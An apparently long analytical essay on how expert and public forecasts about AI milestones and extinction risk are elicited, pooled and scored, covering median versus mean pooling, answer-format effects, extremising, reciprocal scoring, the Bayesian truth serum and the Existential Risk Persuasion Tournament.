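The pooling rule matters much more. Suppose five experts give a milestone chances of 1, 2, 5, 60 and 90% by 2040. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For 2100 they give 5, 70, 95, 99 and 100%, so the mean is 74% and the median is 95%. The median is below the mean at the earlier date and above it at the later one, and Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted. A pooled forecast based on medians therefore looks more confident than one based on means.

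He chose the median, but with "very low" confidence that it is better. Its main advantage is that taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Means don't have this property, and the mean of the years is useless when a few people give huge numbers.

He also considered averaging the odds geometrically, which means multiplying *n* experts' odds together and taking the *n*-th root. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, this gives 3.2%, compared with an ordinary mean of 5.5%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the geometric result drops to 1.0%, but the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%. The method gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight, which is good if the forecasters have reasons for them. It fails here because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 100%, and a single such curve can decide the result.

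Finally, he combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast. Here are the years by which the pooled forecasts from the 2023 survey reach 20, 50 and 80%:

| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's calculation gives 2110 for an even chance of FAOL, while Grace and colleagues report 2116.)

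The date 2843 results mostly from using the mean. The FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The mean can't reach 80% until many of the low forecasts have risen substantially, which takes centuries on the fitted curves. The median passes 80% once slightly more than half of the experts' forecasts do.

Adamczewski recommends never reducing the survey to the single year by which the chance of automation reaches 50%. He would instead report that the median expert gives automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. A single year leaves out both the median expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. It also looks far more precise than it is, because it can move by decades depending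 on choices that nobody can show to be right.

This is good advice, and the spread among experts is probably its most useful part. Respondents may not realise how large this spread is. The middle 70% of answers to the fixed-probabilities question ranged from 7 to 50 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% said "a lot".

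Combining the two milestones is harder to defend. If HLMI and FAOL are the same thing, combining them averages out the effect of the wording, but if respondents understood them differently, the combined date is a forecast of neither milestone. Adamczewski is only moderately confident about this step.

His shortest summary, that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", also has a drawback, because it could lead a planner to ignore the years before 2048. The forecast gives a one in five chance that full automation will be feasible by then, and a quarter of the experts put that chance above 60%.

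### 5% or 1 in 15 million

Changing the format of an answer can matter even more than changing the question. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a test, published by the institute in 2023, that asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" next to sample risks such as being struck by lightning.

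The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% chance corresponds to an expected 410 million deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 550. Averaging the two probabilities does not help, because an ordinary average gives 2.5% and a geometric average gives about 1 in 17,000.

Asking for a percentage probably raises the answer. People mostly enter whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may put 1 or 5 without believing the chance is as high as one in twenty. The odds format makes it easy to give a much smaller number, but it also supplies examples, which can act as anchors. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than being killed by lightning may simply pick odds longer than the most remote example listed.

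Taken literally, 1 in 15 million is hard to believe. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one by 2100 is a little under 1 in a million. Someone who really meant 1 in 15 million would have to think humanity would very likely survive such an impact, and that war, disease and technology together add almost nothing to the risk.

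People therefore probably had neither number in mind before the interviewer asked. Most have probably never thought about the chance of extinction in numbers, and believe only that it is small. The format then turns "small" into a figure. The odds format is better suited to people who have already worked out a tiny probability, but everyone else's answers depend on the examples.

A survey organiser could test how definite a respondent's belief is by asking for comparisons, such as whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full pack or throwing six sixes in a row. Each answer narrows the range of probabilities without requiring a number, much like the two-colored disc in the SRI interview. Giving different respondents different example risks would also show how much the examples influence the answers. If the median changes with the examples, it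 shouldn't be used as an estimate of what people believe.

AI Impacts argues that its figures on extinction don't depend on wording. Its *FAQ* reports that in 2023 it asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways, and the median was 5% for three and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the exact description of the disaster matters little. But researchers answered all four questions in percentages, so the similar medians don't show what the same people would have answered in odds.

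In a reply to the forum post, one of the institute's researchers treats the result as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, separate from the general effect of question wording. That seems right but incomplete. The difference between 5% and one in millions can't arise for an event that people think has a 40% chance, but it could arise for FAOL, because the typical respondent in the fixed-years group gave it a 0% chance within ten years and 2% within 20.

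### A share of votes or a probability

The forum post mainly criticized a different survey by the same institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, develop new cures for cancer and outdo any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, it would still handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

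According to the post, even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and respondents could not choose stagnation. The three options could anchor the answers by making fast progress look normal. The institute's researcher replied that panelists chose the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both could be right, but measuring how much the options influenced the answers would require a second version of the question with a scenario of almost no progress, and the panel saw only one version.

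A second objection concerned what the numbers measured. The institute had asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it presented these figures as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

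The question was indirect because no official statistic will show which scenario best describes 2030. The institute can instead count the panelists' votes and use the result to score the forecasts and reward the good ones.

But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In the same way, three invented experts can all expect 23% of the panelists to choose "rapid" and still disagree about how likely rapid progress is:

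| What the expert believes | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that most panelists choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| The panel will be unanimous, with a 23% chance that it chooses "rapid" | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 10% chance that 86% choose "rapid"; otherwise 16% do | 23% | 10% |
| Exactly 23% will choose "rapid", whatever happens | 23% | 0% |

The institute's original reading holds only for the expert in the top row, who expects everyone to agree in 2030. Such agreement is unlikely, since panelists already disagreed in 2025 about whether the slow scenario had happened. Even this expert might have answered 0%, because the most likely result is that nobody chooses "rapid".

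The institute's researcher at first defended the use of probabilities and offered only to add the words "best matching". After further criticism, notably from the blogger titotal, the institute changed the report, which by 2 December 2025 stated that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new sentence is accurate, but a planner can learn little from it about how likely rapid progress is. To get a probability, the institute could ask how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will choose "rapid".

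## Forecasting tournaments and questions that cannot yet be settled, 2011–2026

Unlike surveys about 2050, forecasting tournaments consist of many questions that will soon have answers. The organisers score every participant, so they learn who forecasts well and what improves accuracy. The largest tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, had several university teams compete to forecast world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and ran until 2015.

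### Skill on questions of a year or less

The volunteers answered about 500 questions, most of which closed within a year, on subjects such as elections, wars and exchange rates. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training, to measure the effect of each. Teamwork helped more than the training course described earlier. Tetlock and Gardner report that in the first year teams were 23% more accurate than people who worked alone.

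After each year, the project put roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, the superforecasters, in teams together. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the next year, whereas most would have dropped back to the average if they had only been lucky. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other volunteers were about events 100 days away. Some of this advantage came from having good teammates, but the project gave all its superforecasters such teammates, so its data can't be used to measure how much they helped.

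### Extremising

The project also gained accuracy from arithmetic. After averaging the volunteers' probabilities, its statisticians pushed the result away from 50%, which they called extremising. With an average of $\bar p$ and a number $a$ greater than 1, the new forecast is

$$\hat p = \frac{\bar p^{\,a}}{\bar p^{\,a} + (1-\bar p)^{a}}$$

Suppose two people both start from 50%, find different pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces would be more confident. Each piece turns odds of 1 to 1 into 7 to 3, so together they give 49 to 9, or 84%. The formula gives the same answer with $a = 2$. If both had read the same article, 70% would be right and $a$ should be 1.

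Extremising therefore helps when forecasters hold different evidence and does harm when they share it. In this example, extremising when they share evidence raises the expected Brier score by 0.02, as does failing to extremise when their evidence differs. Tournament organisers can find a good value of $a$ by trying several on settled questions. They cannot do this for a panel on the year 2100, because its questions are not yet settled, and its members may well have read the same few papers.

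The formula also treats 50% as the starting point, which is wrong for rare events. Suppose the two people start from 10%, the usual frequency of such an event, and each raises that to 30% on different evidence. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say 62%, but with $a = 2$ the formula lowers the average of 30% to 16%. If organisers don't know the usual frequency, as with an event that has never happened, they can't tell whether to raise or lower the average.

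### Paying people to predict one another

Tetlock and Gardner write that in Tetlock's earlier research the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. Tetlock doesn't claim that forecasting skill extends far into the future. Beyond that range, tournament organisers lack both evidence that anyone is skilled and a way to reward accuracy.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to score forecasts on questions that cannot yet be settled. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in 1936, a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose.

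Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can all settle on a lazy answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the others always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

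The method's weakness is clearer in a second model from the same paper. A forecaster has a best estimate $b$, expects the others to average $m$, cares about the truth with strength $\alpha$ and about the prize with strength $\pi$. The best number to report is

$$f = \frac{\alpha\, b + \pi\, m}{\alpha + \pi}$$

Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster has one unbiased piece of evidence and knows nothing else about the others. Each forecaster then expects the others to agree, so $m$ equals $b$ and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. But when people have argued about a subject for years, forecasters know that others disagree with them. Someone who puts a risk at 3%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth would do best to report 1.5%.

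Private knowledge causes a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing by using an obscure article that the other team has missed. The paper proposes using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the prize depends on the team's median, which will hardly move unless the finder persuades many teammates.

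In June 2021, the team tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third was entered in a random prize draw. The typical member of the first group was 0.19 standard deviations more accurate than the typical member of the third, and the typical member of the second was 0.18 more accurate.

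Rewards for accuracy did slightly better on a second measure, which added up the squared distances of each person's five quantiles from the truth. A person could improve their score on this measure by moving all five quantiles to the same best guess, so it is weak evidence about which reward produces honest ranges.

The experiment shows that people will work as hard to match good forecasters' predictions as to predict the actual outcome. It is a weaker test of long-run forecasting, because the superforecasters they had to match were competing for an accuracy prize on questions that closed within a month. On a question about 2100, neither team could be scored against the outcome in time, so each would only be trying to match the other's forecasts.

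The team's second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid as things stood, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths very similarly (correlation 0.83). But their pooled median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, and the country had passed 316,000 for that year by the end of September.

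The 2020 result lay near the forecasters' 75% quantile, so it wasn't a bad miss, but the teams' agreement gave no warning of either error. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they could make the same mistakes. The reward also affected honesty somewhat. Of the 19 forecasters who answered a later anonymous survey, seven admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief.

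### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed a different reward in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Their own answer then earns

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share giving that answer}}{\text{geometric average of the predicted shares}}\right)$$

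Suppose 40 of 100 experts answer yes when asked whether AGI will arrive by 2060. Those 40 each predict that 35% of the group will say yes, while the other 60 each predict 20%. The geometric average of the predictions is 25.0% for yes and 73.6% for no. Experts who answered yes therefore score ln(0.40/0.250) = 0.47, and those who answered no score ln(0.60/0.736) = −0.20. The full score also rewards experts for predicting the shares accurately.

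People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do, as the experts in the example did, and the scheme relies on this tendency. Someone who believes the answer is yes expects others to underestimate how many people will say yes, and so expects yes to earn the most. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

Prelec and others later used the same idea to pick the right answer from a divided crowd. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. But more people say no than the crowd predicts, because even those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to say yes. Choosing the answer that was more common than predicted beat a majority vote on questions with known answers.

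The same pattern would be much harder to interpret in answers about AI. Members of a small school with a mistaken theory also know that most of their colleagues disagree, while those colleagues may barely know that the school exists. The school's answer would then be more common than predicted, just like the right answer about Harrisburg. The truth serum can reveal what people believe, but not whether they have good reasons for believing it.

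### Near-term questions that bear on the long run

Organisers can partly check a long-run estimate against events by asking near-term questions whose answers should change it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, suggests having forecasters predict one another's judgments of how informative such questions are.

Suppose two people disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2040, and someone proposes asking whether an AI system will run a small company without help by 2028:

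| | Chance of AGI by 2040 now | If the answer for 2028 is yes | If it is no | Implied chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 65% | 50% | 67% |

The last column follows from the others, because a forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. For A, 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%. The two forecasters therefore also disagree about 2028, and the outcome will be evidence for one forecaster's view over the other's.

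But most of their disagreement will remain whatever the outcome. The gap of 40 percentage points will shrink to 30 if the answer is yes and to 35 if it is no. By A's estimate, learning the answer would lower the expected Brier score of the 2040 forecast only from 0.160 to 0.153. Few questions about the next two years reveal much about the next 15 or 75, and nobody can check before 2040 whether A and B gave this one the right weight.

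### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in a tournament about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), it had 172 questions, and 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts specialised in different threats, and about 30 of them answered as experts on AI.

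The participants worked from June to October in four stages, first alone and then in teams, which wrote up the main arguments on each side. According to Hadshar, who described the results with the institute, people gave their own forecasts for years after 2030 and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended on these predictions of other people's forecasts. Keeping the two separate avoids the pull towards other people's opinions in the pandemic study, but it means that nobody earned that score by thinking harder about the risk itself. Participants could win further prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

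A catastrophe was an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that even the Black Death might not qualify, since it killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
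| Catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high, but that ratio means less because few people's beliefs are precise enough to distinguish one in 5,000 from one in a million.

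Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of argument. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Dalkey's students had moved readily towards a median given without reasons, but they had no settled opinion about the number of telephones in Africa. The tournament at least didn't produce the kind of false consensus that worried Sackman.

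Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when there is little risk that the outcome will embarrass them. As evidence, they note that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This evidence is weak, because anyone who sincerely thinks the danger begins only with far more capable systems would give the same answers.

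In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores, who predicted others' forecasts well, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five AI experts. Hadshar thinks these lower figures may deserve more weight if high reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy, but adds that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

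Reciprocal scores are also unreliable when people assume that others think as they do, because anyone far from the median then scores badly, whether or not they are right. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and someone who believes the risk is 5% predicts a median of 3%, while someone who believes it is 1% predicts the median exactly. The second person gets the better reciprocal score even if the true risk is 5%.

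Accuracy scores on near-term questions don't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed about equally well on the 38 near-term questions resolved by mid-2025.

### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025, the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the survey whose scenario question caused the dispute described earlier. The panel launched with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute sends them new questions every month and plans to continue until 2028. It can score many of the answers against published statistics or test results. It can score the rest, including answers to the scenario question, against the panel's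 later votes.

The panelists also explain their answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts in the first three rounds comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If debate removed all the disagreement but left each expert's uncertainty unchanged, the pooled range would narrow by only about 30%, because its width depends on the square root of the variance.

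The institute can also ask the same people the same question again, whereas in RAND's study nobody could tell whether opinions had changed or only the panel's membership. The eighth round, in April and May 2026, repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

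The gap between the two groups therefore halved in nine months, without a tournament designed to make them persuade each other. Events probably changed the superforecasters' views more than arguments had in 2022. The comparison is loose, though, because importance is much less divisive than extinction.

The same round asked about AGI. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. If it happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

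Unlike the scenario question, this one asks for a probability. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who gave the median expert answer to every question would put the chance of that at 80%. The same forecaster would therefore give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%), and would reach an even chance only in about 2058.

The answers also depend on what panelists assume about the panel. The panel is due to end in 2028, so anyone who expects AGI in 2050 has to guess who would be voting by then and how quickly they would agree. Someone certain that AGI will exist in 2045 could still give a later date because they expect experts to argue about the definition.

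Some of the panel's questions should give earlier evidence. One is when an AI system will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the superforecasters are right, that will be a reason to trust them more on the next few years of AI, but only a slight reason to trust them on 2047.

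### Should governments use such probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on forecasts of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as car insurers do, or by using a reliable model. Astronomers use both for asteroid impacts, because they have counted many small ones and understand the physics of large ones. Extinction from AI has no close precedents and no reliable model, so the forecaster can only appeal to a track record.

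The two computer scientists argue that a track record can't help with rare events. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second knows them too but never gives a probability below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the first forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

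That number is so large mainly because the two people in the example forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, since their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. About 80,000 questions are then enough, and only some 800 of those concern such rare events. An organiser who asked only about rare events could therefore detect the exaggeration with under a thousand questions. That is a lot but possible, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call the exaggeration undetectable. Their doubt that skill at forecasting rare political events would carry over to forecasting extinction from AI is better founded.

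They also think that reciprocal scoring will work worse from now on. Anyone who enters a similar tournament can look up the 2022 medians and stay close to them, so later forecasts may agree more without any new evidence. This is a good objection, and it applies to all long-run panels whose earlier results are public.

Their argument that scoring rules inflate the estimates is less convincing. They reason that someone unsure of a small risk will choose the high end of the range, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast of nearly zero. But suppose a person thinks that a one in a million risk and a 1% risk are equally likely. Their overall probability is about 0.5%, which is also the forecast with the best expected score. In relative terms, it is much closer to the high end because it is the average of the two risks, not because the scoring rule has distorted it.

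Their main objection is political. A government that forbids companies to release AI models openly burdens people who may not share its fears, so it owes them reasons, and a median of 3% isn't one. They don't object to forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on employment, where a forecaster can build a relevant record.

*Doom Debates*, a podcast whose host takes the risk of extinction seriously, replied in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay misunderstands the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and deny only that these can justify coercion, so the reply misses their main point. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to see who has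 been right about AI progress, but neither side disputes that they can show this for milestones.

A reader commenting under the essay raises a better objection. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident about how restrictions would change it. A government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate, even if it never states one.

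Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Take an invented measure that costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk of extinction by 2100, with 8.2 billion people alive:

| Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | 2.5 million | $4,000 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 310,000 | $32,000 |
| One in a million | 82 | $122 million |

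American government agencies value a life saved at more than $10 million, so the measure is worth its cost on either group's estimate, even though the two estimates still differed eightfold after four months of argument. The measure stops being worthwhile only if the risk is below about one in 80,000, roughly a 300th of the superforecasters' figure. An error that large is conceivable, since the public's answers about extinction differed by a far larger factor depending on whether people were asked for percentages or odds.

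The table also assumes that the measure removes one hundredth of the risk, and none of the forecasts above supports that number. Sarma and colleagues likewise complain that officials can rarely learn from forecasts whether a particular action would change the probability. Following the example of the pandemic study, organisers would need to ask for one forecast for the world on its current course and another for a world in which the measure takes effect immediately.

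## What a spread of answers shows: different evidence or different stance

After four months of argument in 2022, the AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. A planner needs to know the source of such a gap to decide what to do about it. The groups may have different evidence or different models of the world, in which case more research could narrow the gap. The gap may also reflect stance, a general disposition that shifts a person's answers whatever the question. Or the survey method may have produced it, in which case there is no real disagreement to explain.

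### Patterns that the method produces

People round their answers, which can make a panel look split into camps when it isn't. Suppose 100 experts' best guesses for a date are spread smoothly from 2036 to 2054, and each expert names the nearest decade. Every answer is then 2040 or 2050. If the organiser asks in 2026 for a number of years instead, people round to 10, 20 or 25, and the answers cluster at 2036, 2046 and 2051. Asking half the panel each way reveals the rounding, because the clusters move when the wording changes. The median answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were all round numbers of years, so rounding is probably common there.

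An organiser who needs a number for every answer may record "never" as the latest year on the form, such as 2100. Experts who answered "never" then appear to expect the event in 2100. RAND avoided this in 1964 by ranking "never" after every date, which gives a meaningful median as long as fewer than half the panel choose it.

Cutting off extreme values has a similar effect. In their survey on AI and the American economy, Karger and colleagues counted growth above 10% a year as 10%, and a labor force participation rate (the share of adults working or looking for work) below 45% as 45%. This keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the results. But in the forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress, about 14% of the economists' pooled probability lay below the 45% floor. That 14% may only be the lower tails of many economists' forecasts, but stacked at the edge of a chart, it looks like a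 small, separate group of pessimists.

Some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If 30 of 100 experts do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, and the other 70 average 10%, the mean is 22%, which reflects neither group's view. A question about a later date helps to identify them. Someone who thinks there is an even chance by 2040 should give a higher figure for 2070, while someone with no opinion will probably write 50% again.

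Pooling can hide two camps. In an invented panel, ten experts each expect AGI around 2040 and ten around 2060, all with normal curves. The table gives the pooled chance that AGI arrives in each of three years:

| Width of each expert's curve, and pooling rule | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 5 years, averaged probabilities | 4.0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | Two |
| Standard deviation 5 years, averaged quantiles | 1.1% | 8.0% | 1.1% | One |
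| Standard deviation 12 years, averaged probabilities | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.1% | One |

When forecasters fall into two camps, averaging their quantiles hides the split, however wide or narrow their individual forecasts are. Averaging their probabilities shows two equally large camps only if their centres are more than two standard deviations of an individual forecast apart. The same two camps can therefore disappear from the average if their members express more uncertainty.

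Converting dates to probabilities can instead turn one cluster into two. Suppose experts' median dates for the automation of every occupation form a single hump around 2080, with a standard deviation of 30 years, while each expert's probability distribution has a standard deviation of only 8 years. When the organiser asks for the probability by 2080, 37% of the experts give less than 10% and another 37% give more than 90%. The clusters near 0 and 100% that Adamczewski found in the AI Impacts data may likewise show only that the individual distributions are too narrow.

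### Tests for genuine structure

The easiest test is to reword the question and ask the same people again some months later. Clusters that come from rounding or wording will move or vanish. If membership is random, about half the members of two equally large clusters will switch. Stable clusters show that people have settled opinions, but a stance can be at least as stable as a belief based on evidence, so this test can't separate the two.

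Conditional questions show what groups of forecasters disagree about. Suppose one group expects the economy to grow by 4% a year and another expects 2%. If both say 4% when the organiser tells them to assume rapid AI progress, they differ only over how likely that progress is. If the gap remains, they disagree about how that progress would affect growth.

To detect a general lean, the organiser can add questions on unrelated subjects, such as volcanic eruptions, elections and sports results. A simple model of person $i$'s probability for question $j$ is

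$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = q_j + s_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_j$ is the typical answer to the question, $s_i$ is the person's lean across all questions, and $e_{ij}$ is what is particular to that person's view of that question. Suppose a panelist gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance while the typical answer is 10%. The panelist's odds are 2.25 times the typical odds. If their odds on the unrelated questions are usually about twice the typical odds, removing the lean lowers the 20% to 11%, leaving hardly any disagreement about AGI. The questions have to be unrelated because someone who expects fast AI progress may forecast fast growth in solar power for that reason, which would reflect a consistent model of the world rather than a lean.

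A vignette is a short description of an invented case that gives everyone the same facts. An organiser could describe an AI system's abilities, errors and cost, and ask whether it counts as high-level machine intelligence. Since nobody has private information about an invented system, any disagreement comes from the definition or from how people use the answer scale.

Vignettes would also help to measure the influence of demographers' values. In the 2023 survey of demographers, agreement with arguments about mortality predicted estimates of life expectancy only weakly, so values may have influenced the estimates, but this result doesn't show that they did. An organiser could give demographers 40 years of birth records from an unnamed country and ask them to forecast its fertility 50 years later. If those who see population decline as bad forecast a stronger recovery than the others do, their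 values are probably affecting their forecasts. They may also have read different research on other countries, so the organiser should ask for their reasons.

The organiser can ask about events in the next few years. Groups with different models of AI progress should usually disagree about some of these events, and the outcomes will favour one group. If the groups agree about everything until 2030 and disagree only about later events, no early outcome can show which group is right, but this doesn't prove that they differ in stance rather than evidence.

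### Why two groups may fit better than one

Statisticians look for clusters with mixture models. Such a model treats the answers as coming from two or more groups, each with its own curve, without knowing who belongs to which:

$$f(x) = w\,f_1(x) + (1-w)\,f_2(x)$$

The share of people in the first group is $w$. The computer starts with a guess at the two curves, calculates how likely each answer is to belong to each group, and re-estimates the curves from those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If the groups are equally large, with one centred on 2040 (standard deviation 5 years) and the other on 2060 (standard deviation 10 years), an answer of 2050 is 2.2 times as probable under the later group's curve, so it has a 69% chance of belonging to that group.

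A mixture of two normal curves can always fit the answers at least as well as one curve, but it has five parameters instead of two, so statisticians penalize the extra three. With 100 answers, a common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, favors the mixture only if it raises the natural logarithm of the data's probability by more than 6.9.

If two normal curves fit the forecasts better than one, that shows a single normal curve describes the answers badly, not that there are two kinds of expert. Forecast dates typically have a long late tail, and two normal curves usually fit even a single long-tailed group better than one does. Taking the logarithm of the waiting time will often make the second "group" disappear. Two groups may well also appear if researchers pool the answers to AI Impacts' two question wordings without recording who saw which.

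Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose beliefs about AI clustered into two outlooks, one seeing it as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

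The unworried experts may have read less about the danger because they already found it implausible, so we can't conclude that they would worry if they read more. An organiser could test whether reading changes their views by giving the main arguments and the best objections to a randomly chosen half of the unfamiliar experts, then comparing the two halves' later answers.

### How likely the scenario is, and what follows from it

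When forecasts depend on a scenario, the organiser can split a disagreement into two parts. Suppose two invented economists forecast growth as follows:

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if it happens | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 40% | 6% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Economist B | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2.2% |

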